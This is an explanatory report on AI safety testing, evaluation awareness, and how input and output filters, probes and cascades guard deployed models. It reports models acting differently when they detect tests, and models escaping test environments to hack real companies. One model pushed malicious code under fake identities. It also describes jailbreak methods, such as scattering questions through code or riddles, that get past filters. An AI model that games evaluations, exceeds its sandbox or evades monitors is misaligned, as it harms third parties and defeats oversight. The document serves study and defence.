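Experiments on whether awareness of being tested changes a model's behaviour have produced mixed results. In one study of OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, summarised in *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights September 25*, covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2% when researchers removed signs of this awareness from the models' written reasoning, and fell from 24.5% to 18.6% when they inserted such signs. But *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues, who found that a reasoning model's behaviour changes little when its output identifies the situation as a test. Anthropic likewise found only modest effects in Claude Sonnet 5, even though that model's internal state largely distinguished tests from real use.

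These results may not conflict, since the studies looked at different models and different behaviour. But an effect as large as the one in the o3 and o4-mini study would be serious, because a developer that measured a 13% rate of covert action in testing could be releasing a model that acts covertly nearly twice as often when it does not detect that it is being tested.

Testers respond in several ways to models that recognise tests. They make scenarios more realistic. AISI, for example, simulates an AI company using the model for safety research. When models from 2025 were asked to tell some simulated coding sessions from real ones, they did little better than guessing. Researchers with access to a model's internals can also adjust its internal activity. *A Calibrated Instrument* describes work by Hua and colleagues, who deliberately trained a model to behave differently when it recognised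 a test, then used such an adjustment to make it behave in the test as it did with real users. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports at least one case in which an outside evaluator declined to give a verdict on a model because the model mentioned being tested so often.

Reading a model's reasoning for signs that it has detected a test is becoming less reliable, because models can do more reasoning without writing it down. AISI found that GPT-6 Astra could solve mathematics problems without written working that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, up from about six minutes for earlier models. Such a model could presumably detect a test without mentioning it.

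### What changes after release

Even an accurate test covers only one version of a model in one set-up. A company can later connect the same model to new tools. techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report* notes that agents with search or the ability to run code are becoming more useful for parts of biological design. A user with a large budget may also give the model more computing time than its testers did.

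Further training can make a test result out of date within weeks. AISI tests models' hacking skills on simulated networks called cyber ranges. In May 2026, about a month after the launch of Claude Mythos Preview, it reported that a newer version of the model had completed one range in six of ten attempts and another, which no model had completed before, in three of ten (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*).

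New uses change the risk even if the model stays the same. A wrong figure in a chatbot's draft letter is a nuisance, but the same mistake could cost someone their income if a public office uses the model to sort benefit claims. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) argues that tests before release can catch some kinds of failure but can't fully predict how a system will behave with real people, data and other software.

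A staged release lets the provider learn from real use while limiting the damage. Suppose the product with 10 million daily uses first goes to 1% of its users, who make 100,000 requests a day, and the model fails once in every 100,000 requests. The provider could expect about seven failures in a week, compared with about 700 under a full release. It would have needed 300,000 test runs without a failure to rule out such a rate before release. A staged release works only if someone notices the failures and the first users resemble the later ones. Invited testers may not resemble later users, and an attacker can wait for the general release.

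The Institute for Security and Technology argues that control should come to rely mainly on staged release, live monitoring, incident handling and repeated authorisation, though predeployment tests would still be necessary. But Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind AISI's December findings, that many of the properties that let a monitor catch a misbehaving agent are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected. AISI still considers monitors useful, especially against misbehaviour that is hard to hide or takes long reasoning. A provider that has published a model's parameters, however, cannot monitor every copy or recall them.

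### When models under test reached outside systems

In the summer of 2026, several models reached real organisations' systems during tests. On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that some of its models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, had left a test environment without human direction and hacked into the live systems of Hugging Face, another US AI company. The models did this to cheat on their own evaluation, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

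Other companies soon reported incidents too. *Why U.S. AI models keep "breaking out"* (Xinhua, 2026), an analysis by China's state news agency, describes how three Anthropic models accessed or interacted with the systems of three organisations after internet access was accidentally left on during internal tests. In early August, Meta confirmed that one of its models had hacked into another company's systems during cybersecurity testing. By the end of September, Anthropic had reported four cases, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). The incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta reportedly involved the same testing vendor (Ofonagoro, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta AI Breaches Shared the Same Testing Vendor*). If so, developers that appear to test separately can share a weakness.

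AISI also had an incident, in a test that asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately given the model internet access, and Anthropic's cyber safeguards for general-release models were off. In nine of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the scope of the test that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In one run, it tried to get malicious code into a project run by unrelated developers and used fake identities to persuade the maintainer, who rejected the code. Across seven models, AISI counted 19 actions that clearly exceeded the limits of its tests, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. It found no evidence of real-world harm.

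The evidence suggests that Mythos 5 did not attack merely because it thought everything was part of the exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, reran the situation in simulation for AISI and found that the model often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but for invalid reasons. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. If a mistaken belief had been driving the attacks, correcting it should have reduced them. *AI Showed No Mercy, Continuing Its Cyberattack* (Tech Times UK, 2026) reports that the attack rate did not fall when AISI repeatedly edited the model's summary of the situation to make clear that the target was a real person with no part in the test. In a separate experiment by Anthropic, the model stopped in only 5% of replays with added evidence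 that the developers were real. AISI cautions that the model's reasoning may have caused the behaviour or merely justified it.

AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes the changes AISI made before resuming most of its testing around the start of October: tighter limits on internet access, monitoring of tests as they run, and a review of how it designs tests and their environments. By late August, AI developers and cybersecurity firms were also reconsidering their methods, including whether to put cyber tests online, according to Claims Journal's *AI Firms Debate Putting Cyber Tests Online After Model Hacks* (2026). In September, six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, signed a voluntary White House accord under which they should make sure their models do not hack or access systems in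 unintended ways.

Tighter limits can make test results less reliable. AISI had provided internet access because a real attacker would have it. A model without it is safer to test but may score lower than it would when used by an attacker, which is another case of under-elicitation. Testers can simulate the internet instead, but a poor imitation may make it easier for the model to recognise that it is being tested.

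People disagree about how alarming the incidents were. Andrew Soltan, a researcher at Oxford University, told Xinhua that the AISI incident happened only because the testers had intentionally turned the guardrails off, which he thought showed how vital safeguards are. Konstantinos Gkoutzis, a computer scientist at Imperial College London, thought OpenAI had failed to contain its own test and harmed a third party, and that its warning about the model's skills conveniently served as an advertisement. Both points are fair, but testers have to switch safeguards off to find out what a model can do, so they will keep creating these conditions with the newest and least understood models. A risk assessment that only counts harm after release therefore omits any harm caused by the tests.

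### Why bad results count for more than good ones

The argument that predeployment tests give false assurance is strongest when every result is good. A dangerous model could pass every test if the tests were weak, they were run too few times and the model suspected it was being tested. Bengio and colleagues warn that dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release, partly because models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests. According to *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2026), METR has made clear that testing capabilities before release is no longer enough on its own.

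Most of these objections do little to weaken a bad result. If a model gives an expert useful help with a dangerous project, more runs won't change that, and better elicitation can only make the finding worse. Small tests are also good at catching common failures. Mythos 5 went out of bounds in 21% of AISI's runs, and a test of 20 runs would have had less than a 1% chance of missing a behaviour that frequent. Tests before release also led OpenAI to fix the weakness that SecureBio found in GPT-6.2 Astra and to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra.

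Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that developers count bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model believed it was in a simulation. Their results support this, because a model that wrongly decides real people are simulated could also behave badly outside a test.

Good results on propensity tests are harder to interpret. Anthropic and AISI both found that newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 in versions of the July scenario, but they disagree about whether the cause is better training or awareness of the test, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). The 25 experts interviewed for AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* also disagreed about whether a model's behaviour in staged temptations is meaningful evidence. Until someone can separate the effects of training and test awareness, a better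 score on such a test is a poor reason to loosen a model's other safeguards.

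## How do input and output filters work?

Input and output filters are a backup for the main model's own refusals. The weakness that SecureBio found in an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra had not appeared in comparable versions of earlier models, such as GPT-6 Astra. Those versions refused requests about evading DNA screening even with their biological classifiers off. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company trains its models' refusals on biology separately from its classifiers so that the two are less likely to fail in the same cases.

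### Word lists and image matching

The simplest filter blocks any message that contains a word on a forbidden list. It needs very little computation, and the operator can always tell why it blocked a message. But a list that includes "anthrax" also blocks a farmer's question about anthrax in cattle and a fan's question about the band Anthrax, and it misses messages that contain "anthr4x" or describe the bacterium without naming it. Lists work best for text with no innocent use, such as the web address of a known scam.

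Matching works much better for known illegal images, especially child sexual abuse material. Organisations that hold confirmed images convert each one into a hash, a short code computed from the picture, and share the hashes. A filter computes the hash of every image a user uploads and compares it with the shared list. An ordinary hash changes completely if someone alters one pixel, so these filters use perceptual hashes, which change only slightly when someone resizes or compresses the picture. Two images match if their hashes are close enough. The method can't recognise new images, including those an AI model has just generated, so the operator needs a classifier to detect them.

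### From a written policy to a threshold

To build a classifier, developers first need a policy on what to allow and what to block. For the biology filter on ChatGPT agent, a 2025 product that could browse the web and carry out tasks, OpenAI divided content into three main classes. "Biological weaponization" covers help, such as ways to get around DNA screening, that hardly anyone could legitimately need. "High risk dual use" covers practical help with designing, modifying or growing a self-replicating agent, which a vaccine researcher might need as much as an attacker. "Low risk dual use" covers general explanations that wouldn't directly enable anyone to run an experiment.

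The developer then needs examples of both harmful and harmless conversations. People can label real conversations, with specialists handling the hard ones, or a language model can write synthetic ones. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, trained Anthropic's filters for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons on synthetic examples based on a written set of rules. Synthetic examples are cheap to produce and can cover attacks that are rare in real traffic, but they may not resemble the way people actually write. The harmless examples need as much care as the harmful ones, because a classifier trained with nerve agent recipes as harmful examples and cake recipes as harmless ones might learn to detect chemistry in general and block chemistry homework.

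During training, the classifier gives each example a score between 0 and 1. The training software adjusts the classifier's parameters to push the scores of harmful examples towards 1 and those of harmless examples towards 0.

A score of 0.9 means a 90% chance of harm only if harm is as common in real use as it was in training. Suppose half of the training examples were harmful and the scores were accurate for that mixture. Text that scores 0.9 would then be nine times as common among harmful examples as among harmless ones. If only one real exchange in 100,000 is harmful, an exchange with this score has about a nine in 100,000 chance of being harmful.

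The developer chooses the threshold, the score above which the filter acts, by testing the classifier on realistic traffic. To compare classifiers fairly, Cunningham and colleagues set each one's threshold to flag 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations.

Suppose people have 10 million exchanges a day with a chatbot, and 100 of them are harmful. The table shows what one classifier might do at three thresholds. (All the numbers are invented.)

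| Threshold | Harmful exchanges caught | Harmful exchanges missed | Harmless exchanges flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 99 | 1 | About 100,000 (1%) | 0.1% |
| 0.8 | 95 | 5 | About 10,000 (0.1%) | 0.9% |
| 0.95 | 80 | 20 | About 1,000 (0.01%) | 7% |

At a threshold of 0.8, the filter catches 95% of harmful exchanges and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones. With 100 harmful exchanges and about 10 million harmless ones, it flags 95 harmful exchanges and about 10,000 harmless ones, so fewer than one flag in 100 is correct. This happens because harmless exchanges are so common that even a tiny false positive rate produces far more false flags than true ones, not because the classifier is bad.

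Lowering the threshold to 0.5 would catch four more harmful exchanges a day and interrupt 90,000 more harmless ones. That might be a good tradeoff if each harmful exchange could help someone build a weapon, and a terrible one if the filter is designed to detect insults.

A real operator can't fill in the whole table, because it doesn't know how many exchanges are harmful. It can check the flagged exchanges, but with a threshold of 0.8, the five misses are scattered among nearly 10 million unflagged ones. Someone reading those at random would have to read about two million, on average, to find one miss. Operators therefore have to estimate the miss rate from test attacks, which may differ from real attacks.

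### Language models that apply a written policy

Changing the policy of an ordinary classifier usually means collecting new examples and training it again. A language model can avoid this by reading the policy each time it checks a message. In December 2023, Meta released Llama Guard, a fairly small language model that took a list of forbidden categories along with a conversation, output "safe" or "unsafe", and named any category that applied. With Google's ShieldGemma, released in 2024, the operator asked whether a message broke a given rule and used the probability the model assigned to "Yes" as a score, so the operator could still set a threshold. Meta and Google had trained these models largely on their own categories of harm, so the models were less suited to a company with unusual rules.

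The operator writes the whole policy for gpt-oss-safeguard, an open-weight model that OpenAI released in October 2025. A games company could tell it to allow fictional violence but block threats against other players, and change the rule the next day. The model reasons through the policy before giving a verdict. OpenAI trained it on labelling tasks, rewarded consistent judgements and taught it to explain them, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s gpt-oss-safeguard enables developers to build safer AI*. It is based on an internal tool, Safety Reasoner, which lets OpenAI change a policy in its products faster than it could retrain a classifier. The company often launches a new model with a strict policy and adjusts the policy after seeing how people use the model.

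Earlier in 2025, OpenAI was already using a reasoning model as a filter to check prompts to o3 and o4-mini for signs of chemical or biological threats, according to CADE's *OpenAI deploys new safeguards for AI models to curb biothreat risks*. The filter on GPT-6 Astra uses a specially trained model similar to gpt-oss-safeguard.

Reasoning takes more computing power and time than producing a simple score, which matters when a filter has to check millions of messages. It also isn't always more accurate. OpenAI has acknowledged that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still do better. When the filter is a language model rather than a word list, an attacker can also try to manipulate it by putting instructions in the text it checks.

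### Probes inside the main model

A probe is much cheaper because it reuses work that the main model has already done. A language model handles text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. It passes each token through dozens of layers, and each layer computes thousands of numbers called activations. Some patterns in these numbers depend on what the text is about. A linear probe multiplies every activation by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a score:

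score = σ(w · a + b)

Here a is the list of activations, w is the list of weights, b is a constant, and σ is a function that converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. The values of w and b come from training on labelled examples, much as the parameters of any other classifier do.

Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a probe on all the layers of Gemma 3 27B, a Google model, would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. Running a separate four-billion-parameter model as a filter would need about eight billion, roughly 20,000 times as many.

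In their experiments, a probe's scores also agreed less with a separate classifier's scores than two separate classifiers' scores agreed with each other. A probe and a classifier therefore work well together, because one may catch what the other misses. On its own, though, the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests.

A probe works only with the model it was made for. OpenAI trains and tunes its probes, which it calls activation classifiers, separately for each model because the patterns differ. Using a probe also requires access to the model's internals, so a company that only sends requests to someone else's model can't add its own.

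### Why filters check both questions and answers

An input filter can block a request before the main model uses any computing power on it. It can also detect a stated intention that may not be apparent from the answer. For example, if someone says they want to poison a neighbour and then asks about a garden chemical, the answer may contain only information printed on the packaging. An output filter can recognise dangerous information however innocently or strangely the user asked for it.

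Attackers try to exploit the fact that input and output filters check text separately. Cunningham and colleagues describe an attack that scatters the words of a harmful question across computer code and tells the model to reassemble them. The input looks like programming, and the model may follow a further instruction to disguise its answer. In another of their examples, a user poses a riddle about capturing "winter's breath", which stands for hydrochloric acid. The model replies in the same imagery, and an output filter that reads only the reply is unlikely to detect a chemical procedure.

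The proposed remedy is to check the answer together with the question. A filter that has the riddle's clues is much more likely to interpret the reply correctly. The scattered question also becomes easier to detect once the model starts reassembling it.

When a model works as an agent, filters have more to check than the user's messages and the final answer. The agent may find dangerous instructions on a website or send them to another program without showing them to the user. OpenAI's filter for ChatGPT agent therefore also scanned calls to external tools.

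Some filters read the whole conversation because a series of harmless-looking requests can add up to a harmful one, as with the questions about starting an old car without its key. This matters a lot in cybersecurity, where OpenAI expects an attacker to need dozens or hundreds of exchanges with the model to get meaningful help. Earlier messages can also make a request look less suspicious, such as when a user asks for a program that steals passwords after 20 messages about a training exercise. However, an attacker could invent the exercise to get past the filter.

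A filter that rereads the whole conversation at each turn uses a lot of computation. Over 50 turns of equal length, it reads 1 + 2 + … + 50 = 1,275 turns rather than 50. Operators can avoid much of the repetition by storing the results of earlier computations, as Cunningham and colleagues do to reduce the computation needed for their continuous checks.

### Stopping an answer halfway

Chatbots usually show an answer as the model generates it. If an output filter checks only the finished answer, the operator must either delay the whole answer or let the user read text that the filter may later reject. Deleting the text afterwards doesn't help if the user has already copied it.

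Many output filters check an answer in pieces. In higher-risk uses of GPT-6 Astra, probes monitor the model's activations. If they indicate that harmful content may be coming, the system pauses the text on the user's screen while a separate check determines whether the content is harmful. The answer then continues or ends. A user who has asked something harmless notices at most a short delay.

A filter that checks an answer continuously has many chances to make a mistake. If it scores each of an answer's 1,000 tokens, and each score has an independent 0.01% chance of crossing the threshold by accident, the filter would interrupt 9.5% of harmless answers (1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰). Cunningham and colleagues average the probe's scores over 16 tokens during training and use a running average when the model is in service, so that one odd word can't stop an answer.

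Cunningham and colleagues also had to train the probe on examples that carried a single label for the whole exchange. Two answers might begin with the same paragraph on the history of chemistry, but only one then gives a recipe for a poison. Ordinary training would push the probe to score the shared paragraph at 0.5, because it appears once in a harmful example and once in a harmless one. The researchers therefore gave more weight in training to the places the probe scored as most likely to be harmful, so that it could give the history a low score and the recipe a high one.

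Some monitors run alongside the model without holding back its outputs or actions. OpenAI uses this approach to look for misaligned behaviour in GPT-6 Astra, such as an agent making destructive changes that the user didn't request. The monitor reads the agent's reasoning and actions, and can pause or end the conversation. This doesn't slow the agent down, but OpenAI warns that harmful actions can occur before the monitor intervenes. Even a delay of a few seconds may give an agent time to delete files.

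### Putting a cheap filter before an expensive one

A cascade runs a filter that needs little compute on every exchange, then runs a more accurate filter that needs more compute on whatever the first one flags. In the earlier example, the filter with a threshold of 0.8 flagged 95 harmful exchanges and about 10,000 harmless ones. If a second filter kept 98% of the true flags and cleared 99% of the false ones, about 93 harmful exchanges and 100 harmless ones would remain flagged.

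| | Harmful exchanges | Harmless exchanges |
|---|---|---|
| All traffic in a day | 100 | 9,999,900 |
| Flagged by the cheap filter | 95 | About 10,000 |
| Still flagged after the expensive filter | About 93 | About 100 |

Nearly half of the remaining flags are correct, up from under 1%. Even if the second filter costs 50 times as much per exchange, it adds only about 5% to the total cost because it checks only about 0.1% of exchanges (50 × 0.001 = 0.05).

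The expensive filter can't catch the five harmful exchanges that the cheap one missed. But the cheap filter's flags no longer block anyone, so the operator can lower its threshold. At a threshold of 0.5, the cheap filter would pass on 99 harmful exchanges and about 100,000 harmless ones. If the expensive filter performed as before, it would flag about 97 of the harmful exchanges and 1,000 of the harmless ones, which is four more correct flags a day and 900 more wrong ones. Its cost would also rise tenfold, to 50% of the cheap filter's.

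These figures depend on the compute-intensive filter doing as well on flagged exchanges as on others. It probably won't, because the harmless exchanges that reach it are the ones that looked most suspicious. A clearance rate measured on ordinary traffic would therefore be too high.

A cheap first filter can still account for most of a cascade's cost because it reads everything. In one cascade that Cunningham and colleagues tested at Anthropic, the cheap classifier cost about a third as much per exchange as the expensive one and passed on roughly 10% of the traffic, so it accounted for about 77% of the total cost. They later replaced the cheap classifier with a probe, which passed on about 5.5% of the traffic in a month of trials on real use. When the probe passes an exchange on to the separate classifier, the final score combines both outputs, with slightly more weight on the probe's.

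### OpenAI's two-tier biology monitor

In 2025, OpenAI ran two filters in sequence on all ChatGPT agent traffic. A fast classifier flagged content about biology. A reasoning model then classified the response to flagged content under OpenAI's biology policy and determined whether it was safe to show the user. A student's question about photosynthesis would trigger the second check but should still get an answer.

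OpenAI reported recall and precision for each tier. Recall is the share of relevant content that a filter catches, and precision is the share of its flags that are correct.

| Tier | What it looked for | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast classifier | Any biology | 96.0% | 73.7% |
| Reasoning model | Weaponization or practical help with high-risk biology | 83.8% | 64.7% |

OpenAI set the fast classifier's threshold to catch at least 95% of biology content. About a quarter of what it flagged wasn't about biology, but those mistakes only added computing time. Missing biology content is more serious, because the 4% that the classifier missed never reached the reasoning model.

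The product of the two recall figures, about 80%, is a poor estimate of how much dangerous content the monitor caught. OpenAI tested the fast classifier on a sample resembling ordinary use, but tested the reasoning model on deliberately hard cases, including jailbreaks that had fooled an earlier version. The reasoning model presumably performed better on ordinary requests. The precision figure doesn't apply to everyday use either, because it depends on how common harmful examples were in the test.

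A fast classifier can sort text by topic fairly well because "Is this about biology?" is an easier question than "Is this dangerous?", but an attacker can disguise the topic. Cunningham and colleagues instead built their low-compute filter to detect jailbreak attempts.

By September 2026, OpenAI had extended its design to chemistry and cybersecurity. On GPT-6 Astra, several fast classifiers, some of which are probes, check each conversation, and a flag from any one of them triggers the reasoning model. Using several classifiers catches more, but it also produces more false flags for the reasoning model to clear. The filters also block some help that the main model isn't trained to refuse, such as fixing a failed experiment with a respiratory virus.

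### What happens after a flag

When a filter flags an exchange, the operator can block it or take the milder step of passing the request to a weaker model. The weaker model may answer a harmless question well enough, and it is less able to provide dangerous information. Unless the operator discloses the switch, the user may not know why the answers have become worse.

Having a person review every flag is practical only after good filtering. If each review takes five minutes, the roughly 10,000 daily flags from the first filter in the example would require about 105 full-time reviewers. Reviewing the 193 flags left after the second filter would take two people.

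Operators can also act against a user's account. OpenAI may monitor an account more closely, switch it to stricter blocking, restrict its access to advanced biology or cybersecurity capabilities, suspend it, or ban it. GPT-6 Astra can refuse a wider range of requests from users OpenAI considers high-risk. In extreme cases involving biological threats, the company may inform the police.

In its system card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI argues that a single dangerous answer is unlikely to be enough to build a weapon. It says an attacker would probably need tailored help with many steps, so frequent refusals or bans would get in the way even if one answer got through. This is plausible for a novice who runs into trouble at every stage, but the argument is weaker for an expert who is missing only one step. A banned user can also try to open another account, though OpenAI says it has measures against this.

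Reviewing whole accounts also helps with investigations that no single exchange would justify. Gizmodo reported that OpenAI had identified an organised crime network, reportedly based in Cambodia, that was trying to use AI to work more efficiently. It also reported that OpenAI had identified a Russian influence operation that reportedly used ChatGPT to write prompts for video generators.

Repeated flags are better evidence of misuse than one flag, but they aren't independent. A virologist who sets off the biology filter once will probably set it off again. An operator that bans people after a fixed number of flags could therefore ban the specialists it most wants to help. OpenAI and Anthropic try to avoid this with programmes that give vetted users fewer restrictions. OpenAI still monitors these users and blocks the most dangerous kinds of help.

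### Who runs the filters

The provider is usually best placed to filter for the most serious harms because it can put probes inside the model and compare activity across all its customers.

Many businesses instead use a model through a cloud host such as Microsoft or Amazon, which runs it on its own servers. The host can apply its own filters and let customers adjust some of them. The provider may see little or none of the traffic, depending on its agreement with the host.

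Companies that build the model into a product, and deployers that use the product in their work, know the most about what their users should be doing. A bank can block everything unrelated to banking, which wouldn't make sense for a general chatbot. But each company or deployer sees only its own users, so an attacker it blocks can try another service. Whoever downloads an open-weight model decides whether to run a filter.

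When people use a model through another company's app, the provider's filter may flag one dangerous user among thousands who share that company's account. Banning the account would cut everyone off. OpenAI lets such companies attach an identifier for each end user to their requests, so that it can act against one person.

A provider's filters may not cover every way of reaching a model. OpenAI doesn't run its new monitor for misaligned behaviour on one of GPT-6 Astra's programming interfaces, because the model can't reason and use tools at the same time there. On another interface, the monitor can't link certain requests into a single conversation, so it can raise an alert but can't automatically pause the work.

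### Privacy

Every filter examines what people write, and chatbot users write about illnesses, marriages and business secrets. A filter that checks a message and keeps no copy intrudes less than a system that stores messages for weeks or shows them to staff. But without stored messages, a system can't detect a dangerous project spread over 30 conversations, and a reviewer who can't read a message can't tell whether the filter flagged it by mistake.

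OpenAI's privacy policy allows it to use people's prompts to prevent fraud, illegal activity and misuse, and the company uses both automated systems and human reviewers, Gizmodo noted. Some business customers have a stricter arrangement called zero data retention, under which OpenAI keeps neither prompts nor responses after processing a request. However, if a filter flags an image as possible child sexual abuse material, OpenAI keeps it for manual review because US law requires the company to report such material.

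In 2026, Anthropic began requiring business customers who wanted its newest models to let it keep data so that it could look for patterns across conversations. The rule applied even to customers whose contracts had provided for zero retention. The ARC Prize Foundation, which relies on keeping its test questions secret, declined to run its verified tests of Claude Fable 5 under those terms. Anthropic acknowledged in its August risk report that the rule would be unpopular.

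OpenAI proposed a technical way around the conflict that same month. *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes Private Safety Processing, in which automated systems look for signs of misuse across related exchanges while the content stays on servers that the customer controls. In a version then still in development, OpenAI would store the content, but only the customer would hold the keys to decrypt it. If the system finds a risk, OpenAI receives the type of activity and its severity, but not the messages. Axios reported in *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) that OpenAI was testing the system with early customers and planned a wider rollout in September.

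The arrangement protects customers from curious or careless staff, but it makes false flags harder to correct. In the worked example, about half of the flags were wrong even after two filters. A reviewer could clear many of those by reading the messages. Under Private Safety Processing, OpenAI has to decide what to do from a category and a severity level unless the customer chooses to share more, which only an honest customer has a reason to do.

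Customers have no permanent guarantee of zero data retention, because OpenAI reserves the right in its developer documentation to make particular models ineligible for it.

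## How well do filters stop misuse, and what do they cost?

Filters reduce users' privacy somewhat. They also block some harmless requests and use computing power. Whether they are worthwhile depends on how much misuse they stop. Anthropic has published figures on all of these for successive versions of its Constitutional Classifiers, which guard its Claude models against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

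### The first Constitutional Classifiers study

Sharma, Tong and colleagues described the first version in *Constitutional Classifiers* (January 2025). They designed it to stop universal jailbreaks, which are single methods that get past a model's safeguards on the vast majority of harmful requests in a field. Like OpenAI, they reasoned that a novice would need help with many steps to make a weapon, so a jailbreak that works on only one question is much less dangerous. The answers would also have to be detailed and reliable, because a novice can't tell a good answer from a bad one.

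The "constitution" is a written list of what the filter should allow and block. For chemical weapons, it allows explanations of high-school chemistry and lists of common medicines, but blocks help with buying or purifying restricted chemicals. The researchers used a model without refusal training to generate requests in every category, with both harmful and harmless answers. They translated and reworded these examples, combined them with known jailbreaks and had a model generate further attacks. If a new threat appeared, they could edit the list and generate new training data without waiting for examples from real users.

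Anthropic trained one classifier to check requests and another to check answers. It invited outsiders to attack the system through HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounties, which pay people for finding flaws. About 800 people applied, Anthropic invited 405, and an estimated 183 actively took part. They tried to get Claude 3.5 Sonnet to answer ten forbidden questions. Anthropic told them how the system worked, gave them feedback on a first attempt and offered up to $15,000 per jailbreak. An answer counted as a success if it scored at least half as many points on a checklist of relevant details as a typical answer from a model without safeguards.

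The participants spent an estimated 4,700 hours on this (90% confidence interval of about 3,200 to 7,400) and submitted 113 reports. No report had answers to all ten questions, though nine had answers to more than six. When Sharma and colleagues required as much detail as an unguarded model would give, no report had answers to more than five, and no participant had answers to more than six across all their reports.

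The scores probably overstate how useful some of the successes would be to an attacker, because participants often exploited the scoring rather than the filters. Results also depended heavily on the choice of questions, with more than 30 reports answering the easiest but only four answering the hardest. One apparent universal jailbreak turned out to be caused by a fault in the software around the classifiers. Attackers can exploit such faults too, so a red team needs to test the finished product as well as the classifier.

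The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot service, too many refusals for a usable product. The researchers therefore built another version, based on smaller models, with a longer list of allowed content and a constitution limited to chemical weapons. In an automated test with 5,681 attacks of kinds excluded from its training, this version cut the attacks' success rate from 86% to under 5%. It increased refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and raised the cost of running the model by 23.7%.

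No single system both withstood thousands of hours of attack and added very few refusals. The version that people attacked refused 44% of traffic, while the one that raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points was tested only with automated attacks. That increase amounts to about 19 extra refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations. When the researchers used the improved method with the original constitution, which covered all four types of weapon, the false positive rate was about 1.74%.

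Sharma and colleagues also measured what each layer contributed, using a sample of the participants' prompts. Attacks succeeded about 16% of the time on a model with no safeguards and 14% of the time on one with refusal training. Adding the input classifier reduced the rate to 2%, and adding both classifiers reduced it to 0.5%. The rate without safeguards was probably low because participants had changed the questions so much to get past the filters that even a fully cooperative model often missed the point.

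To connect these results to real harm, Sharma and colleagues used a simple model of a project with many steps, which they call illustrative. Suppose an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer for each step, about what the most successful participant achieved. If the project has ten independent steps, the chance of getting all ten answers is 0.6¹⁰, or 0.6%. This calculation leaves out the partial answers that their model allows. An expert who already knew eight of the steps would have a 36% chance of getting the other two answers, even without a second try.

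### The second study

The second study, by Cunningham and colleagues in January 2026, tested the designs from the previous section: an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the question; a cascade, in which a classifier that uses little compute selects what a more compute-intensive one checks; and a cascade that starts with a probe inside the main model. The attacks that had got past the older pair of separate classifiers also made the main model less capable. Claude Opus 4 normally scored 74.2% on a test of difficult science questions, but 49% under one attack and 32.3% under another. A successful jailbreak may therefore give an attacker a considerably worse assistant, although the difference between the two attacks suggests that others could reduce the model's capability less.

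Red-teamers tried to get answers to eight forbidden questions. The table lists an attack as a serious weakness if it got the model to answer more than five of them with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers.

| System | Computing cost (older system = 100) | Serious weaknesses found | Red-team queries | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
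| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two classifiers | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Cascade starting with a probe | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The exchange classifier used 50% more computing than the older system, but red-teamers found serious weaknesses less than half as often. On the older system, they found four attacks that got answers to all eight questions in at least half the usual detail, after 27 hours of work on average. They found only one against the exchange classifier, and it took 100 hours. The first cascade kept the lower rate of weaknesses while using less than a fifth of the exchange classifier's computing. The probe then cut that to about an eighth. If the older system added roughly as much computing as the 23.7% that Sharma and colleagues measured, the final one adds less than 1%.

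The reduction in computing is the study's best-supported result. The improvement in security is less certain because serious weaknesses are rare. Red-teamers found one in 198,000 queries to the final system. At the older system's rate, they would have been expected to find between three and four, but even with no improvement, they would have had about a 12% chance of finding one or none. The evidence is stronger when the three newer systems are combined, with eight weaknesses in 993,000 queries, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the older system. Even this comparison is imperfect, because the systems protected different Claude models and the researchers changed the questions and the bounty between rounds.

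Refusals also fell by less than Cunningham and colleagues' main comparison suggests. They compare the final system's refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% from the first study, but their own version of the older design had a rate of only 0.073%, and the cascade without a probe refused slightly less than the final system. On a service with 10 million daily exchanges, a rate of 0.05% would mean 5,000 refusals a day.

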